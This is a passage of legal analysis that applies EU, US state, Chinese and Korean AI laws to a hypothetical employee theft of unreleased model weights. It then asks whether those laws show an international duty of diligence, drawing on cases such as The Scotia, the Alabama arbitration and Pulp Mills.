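A new pre-training run would produce a separate model, and the company could argue that its security duty had not begun. The product's name would not determine whether the model is separate, since companies choose their own version numbers. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, so relying on a different reading would be risky for a company.

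Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission could fine the company only if it found that the company broke the Act "intentionally or negligently". A company that signed the code could not claim that a dishonest employee was unforeseeable, because every signatory's Security Goal must cover insiders. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the office can demand compliance documents from the company. If the company's register of weight copies omitted the machine that the employee used, or nobody had reviewed access permissions for a year, the Commission would have decent evidence of negligence. If the controls worked and the employee found an unexpected way around them, a fine would be much harder to justify. The Commission must also give the company a hearing and take its commitments under the code into account, so a first fine is unlikely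 to reach the $60 million maximum.

A signatory would have until 10 December to report, though the wording leaves room for argument. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets the five-day deadline for cases where the "involvement" of a model led to a serious cybersecurity breach, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The company might argue that its model was not involved in the employee's theft, but the brackets around "self" suggest that theft by a person counts too. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the code's unanswered questions. A cautious company would report anyway, especially since a report is not an admission of wrongdoing under the code.

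A company that had not signed would have a stronger argument for not reporting the theft, because the Act's own definition of a serious incident does not mention stolen weights. It covers deaths, disrupted infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property or the environment.

In California, the company would not have to report the theft to the state. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires it to regularly send officials summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Outsiders' use of a stolen copy is not internal use, so the summaries need not mention the theft. The bill also prohibits misleading statements about how the company manages catastrophic risk, so the Attorney General could sue if it announced in January that nobody outside the company had its weights.

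California's Attorney General could also sue if the employee succeeded in stealing the weights because the company had ignored its own framework. The maximum penalty for one violation is a sixtieth of the possible EU fine. A signatory would owe a prompt report to EU officials but not to California officials.

On paper, the abandoned diffusion rule required the employee to have an export licence, but the Commerce Department does not enforce it. Trade secret law is a more realistic basis for prosecution, and the Ding case suggests that fairly ordinary precautions by the developer would satisfy a jury. But a server abroad would not by itself prove economic espionage, because the employee might have planned to sell the weights to a private buyer.

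### Laws that have not started, and bills

None of these measures applied on 5 December 2026. The third column shows what each would require if it had been in force.

| Law or bill | Status | Must the company report a theft that has hurt nobody? | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | No | None required |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Starts 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties start in 2028 | No | Yearly audit |
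| FRONTIER Act | Bill in Congress | Yes, within 72 hours | Yearly audit, plus a verifier for the largest developers |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes, within 15 days | Licensed verifier every six months |
| Michigan's H.B. 4668 | Bill in the state legislature | The developer decides | Third-party audit |

The Michigan entries come from *Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Massachusetts also has a pending bill, S. 2630, which CSIS describes as close to California's law.

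New York's law might not cover this theft even after the law takes effect. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. A model that the company trained and stored entirely in California, and had not yet released, might meet none of these conditions. The law would probably cover the model if a few engineers worked on it from a Manhattan office.

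If the same theft happened in Illinois in mid-2027, the framework and audit duties would not yet apply. From 2028, the company could face a penalty of up to $1 million for breaking its plan, or up to $3 million for a repeat violation, the same amounts as in New York.

### If the developer were Chinese or Korean

A developer in Hangzhou that sold the same earlier version in Europe would have the same EU duty, because the Act applies to models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. California's SB 53 might also apply. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that the law does not expressly limit its scope to developers based in the state. But California could have difficulty collecting a penalty from a company with no offices or assets in the United States.

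Chinese law would differ most on reporting. The developer would have to tell the internet regulator within four hours if the theft was serious enough to fall under the reporting rules, which it probably would be. The Data Security Law and the graded protection scheme would also impose a duty to prevent the theft, and officials could show a breach by pointing to a missing control or a failed test. The ordinary maximum fine, roughly $280,000, is lower than California's, but the authorities could also shut the business down.

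A Korean developer's duty would be less certain. The safety duties in South Korea's AI Framework Act would apply to a model this large if it also met the Act's other conditions, but it is unclear whether those duties cover theft. The company could be fined at most about $20,000, and apparently only if it ignored an order to fix the problem.

If the employee of a Korean developer broke into a server to steal the weights, the Network Act would probably require the developer to file a report within 24 hours. It might not require one if the employee used their normal login, even though the stolen weights would be the same.

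### If the weights were public, or somebody got hurt

If the California company had already published these weights, almost every duty to protect them would disappear. The weights would no longer be "unreleased" under SB 53, the code's security commitment would have ended for that model, and export controls do not cover published information. The weights would no longer be a trade secret either.

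Publishing only the earlier version would not have this effect, because the new weights would still be secret. But if a rival released a more capable open-weight model, the code's security commitment would no longer apply to the new weights.

Suppose the weights were secret, and in June 2027 a criminal group uses them to attack a hospital in Chicago, where a patient dies. The company would then have to report the theft in California within 15 days of discovering the incident. If it had signed the EU code, it would have to send the AI Office a further report within ten days of learning that its model had contributed to the death.

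Illinois might also require a report within 72 hours, even though its law had not taken effect when the employee took the file. The law defines the incident as a theft of weights "that results in death or bodily injury", so the incident was arguably complete only when the patient died. The company would reply that this applies the law retroactively to a 2026 theft. Both readings seem plausible.

The death would not create a new duty to have prevented the theft. It would probably affect the size of any penalty, since California sets the amount by the severity of the violation and the Commission must consider its gravity. The death would not help much in proving that the company's security was inadequate, because it would not change what security was in place on the day of the theft.

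### What the laws share, and the CSIS comparison

The AI-specific laws in the EU, the American states and South Korea all use training compute to determine which models they cover. China's data and network laws do not, although its proposed export controls do. The state laws and the EU code also refer to unreleased weights. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* notes that the code calls for background checks on people who might reach "unreleased model parameters".

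California, the EU and China all give companies wide discretion. California lets a company choose what it promises. The EU lets it choose its methods and any attackers it will defend against beyond a required minimum. In China, a company proposes its own protection level, which the police can question.

The laws differ in what they require when a company chooses its defences and after its weights are stolen. The EU code describes in some detail the minimum attacker that defences must withstand, and China's network standard describes one for each security level. California's law mentions only "internal or external parties", and South Korea's names no attacker. The EU code and Chinese rules can require a report before anyone is hurt, but the weight clauses in the three state laws cannot. Illinois requires outside checks every year from 2028, and China requires them regularly for higher-level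 systems, but they are optional in California.

CSIS compared nine frameworks and found that four measures recur: writing a safety framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. It lists weight security separately, as a requirement of every framework except Anthropic's proposal for legislation. CSIS calls that omission surprising, given how valuable the weights are to a developer.

Laws often cover weight security through the first measure, by making it one of the subjects a safety framework must address. In the hypothetical case, for example, California's only security duty came from the company's own framework. Two laws can therefore include all four measures and still differ on whether the company must report the theft.

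The CSIS sample is also limited evidence of agreement among binding laws, because only one of its nine documents, SB 53, was a binding statute in force on 5 December 2026, though the EU code supports a binding duty. The sample consists of six American state bills, the EU code, the voluntary commitments that companies made in Seoul, and Anthropic's proposal. It does not cover China, Japan or South Korea's own statute.

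CSIS attributes much of the resemblance to the fact that the same people and companies worked on several of the texts. Yoshua Bengio, for example, supported California's SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. This overlap makes the resemblance weaker evidence that several legislatures independently reached the same view of good security.

CSIS finds that the state bills have been converging on "narrower disclosure requirements rather than substantive obligations", which has weakened the law as it applies to this theft. The New York State Senate's original text could have made the theft reportable immediately, since a frontier model on an unknown foreign server might well be evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. New York and Illinois both adopted California's injury condition instead. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the result a "de facto national compliance standard".

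## Whether these laws are evidence of an international duty of diligence

If criminals used weights stolen in California to attack a hospital in Portugal, Portugal could bring two complaints against the United States. It could claim that a new rule of customary international law requires every state to make its developers secure their weights, and that the national laws prove this rule exists. Or it could claim that the United States already had a general duty to take reasonable care to prevent activities on its territory from harming other states, and that the national laws help show what reasonable care now requires.

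The claim based on an existing duty needs much less proof. To establish a new rule, Portugal would have to show that states generally require weight security and do so because they believe international law requires it. If states already accept a general duty of care, Portugal only has to show what a careful state would have done. A foreign statute is useful evidence of that, even if its legislators never thought about international law. Similarly, a patient can sue a surgeon for not washing their hands by showing that surgeons owe patients care and that competent surgeons wash their hands, even if no law mentions handwashing. But Portugal's claim works only if the existing duty covers stolen weights, which is disputed.

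### What would prove a new rule

The standard guide to proving custom is the *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) of the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts. The conclusions require separate evidence of the general practice and of the legal belief behind it.

Legislation counts as state practice, even when it governs only a state's own companies. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be universal. Other states must know about it, which excludes some of the pressure that governments put on developers. If the US Commerce Department privately demanded better weight security from a company in return for an export licence, or Chinese officials privately graded a developer's weights as important data, neither act could help form custom until other states found out.

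National laws have become international law before, and fairly quickly. In April 1867 the British steamer *Scotia* collided in the Atlantic with an American sailing ship, which sank. The sailing ship was showing a white light and no coloured ones, so the steamer's crew mistook her for another steamer a long way off. Britain had prescribed lights for its ships in January 1863, and the United States had adopted similar rules in 1864. In *The Scotia*, decided in the term that began in 1871, the U.S. Supreme Court found that more than thirty of the main commercial states, including almost every state with ships on the Atlantic, had accepted these rules "as obligatory" before the end of 1864. The court therefore treated the rules as law of the sea for those states' ships by the time of the collision, little more than four years after Britain issued them.

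Weight security laws are weaker evidence of an international duty than the shipping rules were. Countries' rules on ships' lights were nearly identical, because a coloured light is useful only if the other ship's crew knows what it means. A company in California can protect its weights without Chinese companies using the same methods, so national legislatures have less reason to agree on details, and they have not agreed. For example, reporting deadlines for a theft that hurts nobody range from hours in China to none in California. The commission cites a dispute over Norwegian fishing waters. Some states used a ten-mile limit and others used different ones, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, held that the ten-mile limit had not become a general rule.

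The same court examined national statutes closely in *Jurisdictional Immunities of the State* (2012), a case between Germany and Italy. Italian courts had let victims of German forces in the Second World War sue Germany, which argued that it was immune. Italy cited immunity statutes from ten countries, nine of which denied immunity when a foreign state caused death, injury or damage on the country's own territory.

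The statutes helped Italy less than that count suggests. Two of the nine excluded claims about foreign armed forces, and courts in the other seven countries had never had to apply theirs to foreign forces in an armed conflict. The judges gave most weight to the decisions of national courts that had considered whether a state is immune from claims over its forces' conduct in an armed conflict. Nearly all of those courts had granted immunity, and the judges ruled for Germany.

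A court that took this approach to weight security would look at how authorities had applied the AI laws. It would find very little, since no authority is publicly known to have penalised a developer for weak weight security. The International Court of Justice also noted that states sometimes grant more immunity than international law requires, and that this is not evidence of what the law is. Similarly, a state that requires weight security because it thinks the policy is wise has not accepted that international law obliges it to.

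### How an existing duty takes in new standards

An arbitration over a warship shows why gaps in national law may be no defence. During the American Civil War, a Liverpool shipyard built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy. US diplomats warned the British government during construction, but Britain ordered the ship detained too late. The ship reportedly captured or destroyed seventy American vessels. In 1872 a tribunal in Geneva ordered Britain to pay $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other Confederate cruisers.

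In *The Geneva Award in the “Alabama” Claims*, the arbitration tribunal held that Britain could not excuse its lack of diligence by pleading that its own law gave it too little power to act. It also held that Britain was still responsible for another of the ships, the *Florida*, even though a court in the British colony of Nassau had acquitted it. So the United States could not fully answer Portugal by saying that Congress never passed a law on weight security, or that a California court found that the company followed its own security plan. The lack of a federal law is evidence against a new customary rule, but it might be part of the breach if a duty of diligence already exists.

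The award is a limited precedent because the tribunal applied rules that Britain and the United States had agreed on by treaty for the arbitration, and those rules concerned a neutral government's duties in wartime. The tribunal also did not blame Britain where it had no reason to act. The *Shenandoah* left London as a merchant ship and became a warship only near Madeira, and the tribunal found no lack of diligence up to that point. A narrow majority held Britain responsible for the voyages the ship made after secretly taking on recruits in Melbourne. Governments have had many general warnings about weight theft, but a warning about a particular company's security would be much stronger evidence against them.

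Modern courts have used common state practice to fill in the details of an existing duty. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), decided by the International Court of Justice, concerned two pulp mills that Uruguay had authorised beside a river it shares with Argentina. A treaty between the countries required them to protect the river. The judges read this duty as including environmental impact assessments because the practice had "gained so much acceptance among States" (quoted in the Climate Litigation Database). They found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to co-operate but not its substantive duties to protect the environment.

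This method still requires evidence of what states do, and impact assessments were much more widespread in 2010 than weight security laws are in 2026. The judges left the content of each assessment to domestic law. If a court treated weight security similarly, it might expect a state to make developers assess the risk of theft, but let the state decide how much protection was enough. California's law would do much better under that test than under one based on RAND's SL3. However, the judges added that diligence includes "a certain level of vigilance" in enforcing the rules and supervising private operators, so an unenforced law would not be enough.

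The standard can also rise over time. In 2011, the Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) issued an advisory opinion on states that sponsor deep-seabed mining companies, *Responsibilities and Obligations of States with Respect to Activities in the Area*. The chamber held that measures that were once diligent may stop being so as knowledge improves, and that riskier activities call for stricter measures. States also have to take "reasonably appropriate" measures within their own legal systems.

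An older set of seabed rules required companies to use the best technology available to them, while a newer set for a different kind of mineral required "best environmental practices". The chamber concluded that the higher standard seemed to have become part of diligence, and that the older rules should generally be read in light of the newer ones. Portugal could similarly argue that once some governments require developers to stop criminal gangs and insiders, a government that accepts any security plan at all is no longer diligent. The analogy is imperfect because the sponsoring states belonged to the international authority that adopted both sets of seabed rules, whereas the United States had no vote on the EU's AI Act. Newer laws are also not always stricter. New York, for example, replaced its requirement of reasonable protection with a weaker one.

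The International Court of Justice's July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change described diligence in detail. The table applies the main elements of that description to model weights, which the opinion did not discuss.

| What diligence involves | A possible equivalent for weights |
|---|---|
| Legislation, administrative procedures and an enforcement mechanism | A law that covers weights, and an authority that checks compliance |
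| Use of readily available technology, taking cost into account | Encryption, multifactor login and two-person approval for copying |
| Attention to current standards, whether binding or not | The EU's code and official security guidance |
| Precaution when the science is uncertain | Protection before anyone has publicly confirmed a theft |
| Risk assessment | An assessment of who might steal the weights and what they could do with them |
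| Notifying and consulting other states, as appropriate | A warning to countries that a thief might attack |
| More effort from states with greater capabilities | More from the United States and China than from a poorer country with one small developer |

The element on current standards helps Portugal most, since it lets a court consider non-binding guidance. The national laws are weakest on notification, because none of them clearly requires anyone to warn a foreign government, though New York's regulator may be free to share a report with one.

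Portugal should not expect the same strict standard that the judges applied to climate change, which they justified partly by the unusually strong scientific evidence of harm. Experts still disagree about the higher security levels for weights, and no theft from a frontier developer has been publicly confirmed. But the judges also said that diligence depends on the probability and severity of harm together, so a fairly unlikely theft could call for serious precautions if the model could cause a disaster.

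### Whether the duty covers stolen weights

The pulp mill, seabed and climate cases all concern the environment. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover hazardous activities that cause harm through their "physical consequences". Training a model in California does not physically affect a hospital in Portugal. The hospital would be harmed only if someone stole the model and someone then used it to commit another crime.

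In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. It found Albania responsible after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships, because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning. This principle isn't limited to pollution, but it applies only if the state knows how its territory is being used, and the criminals attacking the Portuguese hospital might be using servers in a third country. The *Alabama* is a closer parallel in this respect, because the ship left British territory and did its damage elsewhere.

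States disagree about whether diligence binds them in cyberspace. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Due diligence*, a legal reference hosted by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, treats it as a general international obligation but notes that the UK, Canada, Israel and New Zealand have described it as one of the "voluntary, non-binding norms" of responsible behaviour. Costa Rica, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Finland, France and Japan are among the states that consider it binding.

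These positions correspond poorly to the laws on weights. Japan accepts the duty but has no law that clearly requires developers to secure their weights. Four of the other states that accept it are EU members whose developers are subject to the AI Act, so a link between the duty and the laws is most likely to be found there. But none of the four is publicly known to have described the Act's cybersecurity clause as a way of meeting an international duty.

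The UN's voluntary norms do not cover the security of model weights before a theft. Governmental experts agreed in 2015 that states should not knowingly allow others to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts involving information technology. A later group explained in 2021 that states are therefore expected to take reasonable steps, within their capacity, to end such activity when it is under way on their territory. A developer's poor security in the months before a theft is not such activity, so a government could follow this norm and still leave the weights exposed.

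Some governments may have strategic reasons to avoid a firmer rule. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) explains that states' positions on sovereignty in cyberspace reflect a trade-off between protection from foreign intrusion and freedom to conduct their own operations abroad. It includes model weights among the things a state may want to control without foreign dependence or manipulation. A similar trade-off could affect states' positions on diligence. A government with frontier developers on its territory would like other countries to respect its control of the weights, but may not want those countries to hold it responsible when a developer loses the weights.

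### Five weaknesses in the evidence

The most obvious difficulty is that only a minority of the world's nearly 200 states have such laws. The EU's explicit cybersecurity duty applies across 27 countries. California has a narrower duty in force, and those in New York and Illinois have yet to begin. China's general laws, and perhaps South Korea's, cover weights without naming them. But most states have no frontier developer to regulate, and the International Law Commission looks mainly for participation by states that have had an opportunity to apply the alleged rule. The lighting rules, similarly, did not need the consent of countries without ships. This answers much of the objection, but it does not explain why the UK, home to Google DeepMind, has no such law.

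American practice is weaker evidence of a new rule. The commission counts the acts of a territorial unit such as California as conduct of the United States, but it usually gives more weight to the central government. President Trump revoked the federal duty to report on weight security, and his administration stopped enforcing the export rule on weights and set up a task force to challenge some state AI laws. In the case between Germany and Italy, one judgment by Greece's supreme court supported Italy, but the International Court of Justice concluded that Greek practice as a whole contradicted Italy's argument. The Greek government had refused to let anyone enforce the judgment, and a special supreme court had later rejected its reasoning.

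The US government has not opposed weight security itself. The executive order of June 2026 committed the country to protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, and officials who object to state AI laws mostly object to the states making them. American practice is therefore inconsistent on who should act but fairly consistent in favouring protection of the weights. But a government can want companies to protect their weights without requiring it. If the United States already has an international duty of diligence, the division between federal and state governments matters much less, because a country cannot use its internal arrangements as an excuse for failing to meet such a duty.

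The EU raises a different problem because it is an organisation, and custom comes primarily from the practice of states. The commission makes an exception where member states have transferred exclusive powers to an organisation, or have given it powers functionally equivalent to their own. The AI Act rests mainly on the EU's power over the internal market, which it shares with its members, so the exception for exclusive powers doesn't fit neatly. The exception for equivalent powers fits better because the Act binds companies in 27 countries much as a national statute would, and the member governments took part in adopting it through the Council. A court should probably give the Act considerable weight, though less than 27 separate decisions, since it came from one legislative process.

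Most of the EU's detailed security measures are in the voluntary code of practice. The International Law Commission does not count companies' conduct as practice that forms custom, but it does count how governments and international organisations respond to that conduct. The European Commission's use of the code to judge compliance could therefore become evidence. A record of decisions that treated certain protections as the minimum would be much better evidence than a list of companies that signed the code.

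The most serious obstacle to a new rule may be that neither the United States nor China has a national law that expressly requires companies to secure weights. The International Law Commission calls the participation of "specially affected States" an indispensable factor in deciding whether a practice is general. For a rule about navigation, these would include coastal states and the states where ships are registered. The United States and China surely qualify for a rule about weights, because they have most of the leading developers.

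But a state is not specially affected merely because it is powerful. TWAILR's *Specially Affected States and Custom Formation* criticises a reading that gives the most powerful states a dominant role in forming custom, which the United States and the UK have invoked. The commission also rejects power as the test. For rules on foreign investment, it would consider the states that receive capital as well as those that export it. The equivalent for weights would include countries whose hospitals and banks a thief might attack. That could be almost any country, so the United States and China have no formal veto.

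No state is publicly known to have claimed that international law requires another state to make its developers secure their weights. A state's silence can count as acceptance only if the circumstances called for a response. A foreign government has little reason to protest when California makes its own companies write security plans, so its silence is very weak evidence of acceptance.

Finally, governments explain these laws without invoking an international duty. The EU adopted the AI Act to improve its internal market and to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. American orders refer to adversaries and competitiveness. A Chinese spokesperson came closer in October 2026 by citing the common security of humanity as well as national security, but did so to justify export controls and made no claim about what international law requires.

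Mixed motives do not prevent a custom from forming. The commission rules out a practice only if states follow it "solely" for reasons such as convenience or political expediency. It also accepts evidence of legal belief from outside the statute, such as diplomatic letters and statements at the UN, though Portugal would still have to produce some. The commission considers a practice more likely to reflect legal belief if it is costly or goes against a state's own interests. Securing weights costs companies money, but it mostly benefits the state that requires it by keeping valuable technology from rivals. A law requiring a government to warn other countries after a theft would be stronger evidence of legal belief, since the warning would embarrass the government and mainly help foreigners.

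A country's motives for passing such a law hardly matter if Portugal relies on the existing duty of diligence. A country that makes its developers encrypt their weights to stay ahead of a rival has still shown that a government can reasonably require encryption.

### Voluntary commitments and scholarship

Voluntary instruments are weak evidence of a new rule, because states do not create custom by following a practice they feel free to ignore. They are more useful for working out what diligence involves, since the International Court of Justice accepts that current standards can come from non-binding norms.

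The G7's 2023 Hiroshima process code of conduct is probably the best of these because it mentions model weights. The United States, the UK and Japan all endorsed it, so each would struggle to argue that it could not have been expected to consider weight security. But the code advises organisations that develop AI, it lets each jurisdiction take its own approach, and China is not in the G7.

Companies made the promises at the 2024 Seoul summit, so these promises do not count as state practice. As hosts, the UK and South Korea welcomed them, which is some evidence that both governments thought it reasonable to secure model weights. But asking for a promise can also suggest that no legal duty exists yet.

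The American and Chinese statements of 2026 are even weaker evidence. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", while China's account said that AI should always remain under human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Neither remark concerned the theft of weights. The United States announced a channel for AI incidents in September, according to Axios, and this could matter more. If either government used it to warn the other about stolen weights and said it had a duty to do so, the warning would be evidence of both state practice and legal belief, provided other states learned of it.

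Scholars had begun to apply duties of diligence to AI before the recent AI statutes were passed. In *‘Handle with Care’*, a chapter written in July 2021 for a handbook on warfare, Coco and Dias (2023) discuss due diligence obligations as a way to manage the risks of using AI. Their work supports starting from existing duties instead of waiting for a new rule, but it cannot show what the later statutes have added.

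Luo (2026) focuses on the companies that supply computing power. Cloud providers can identify their customers, keep records and cut off access in some cases, so a state could meet any diligence obligation it has partly by regulating them. Luo does not claim that the companies themselves have a general duty of diligence under international law. This approach might help secure weights in a country like the UK, whose resilience bill would cover many data centres but not AI developers as such. However, the approach would do little to stop insiders.
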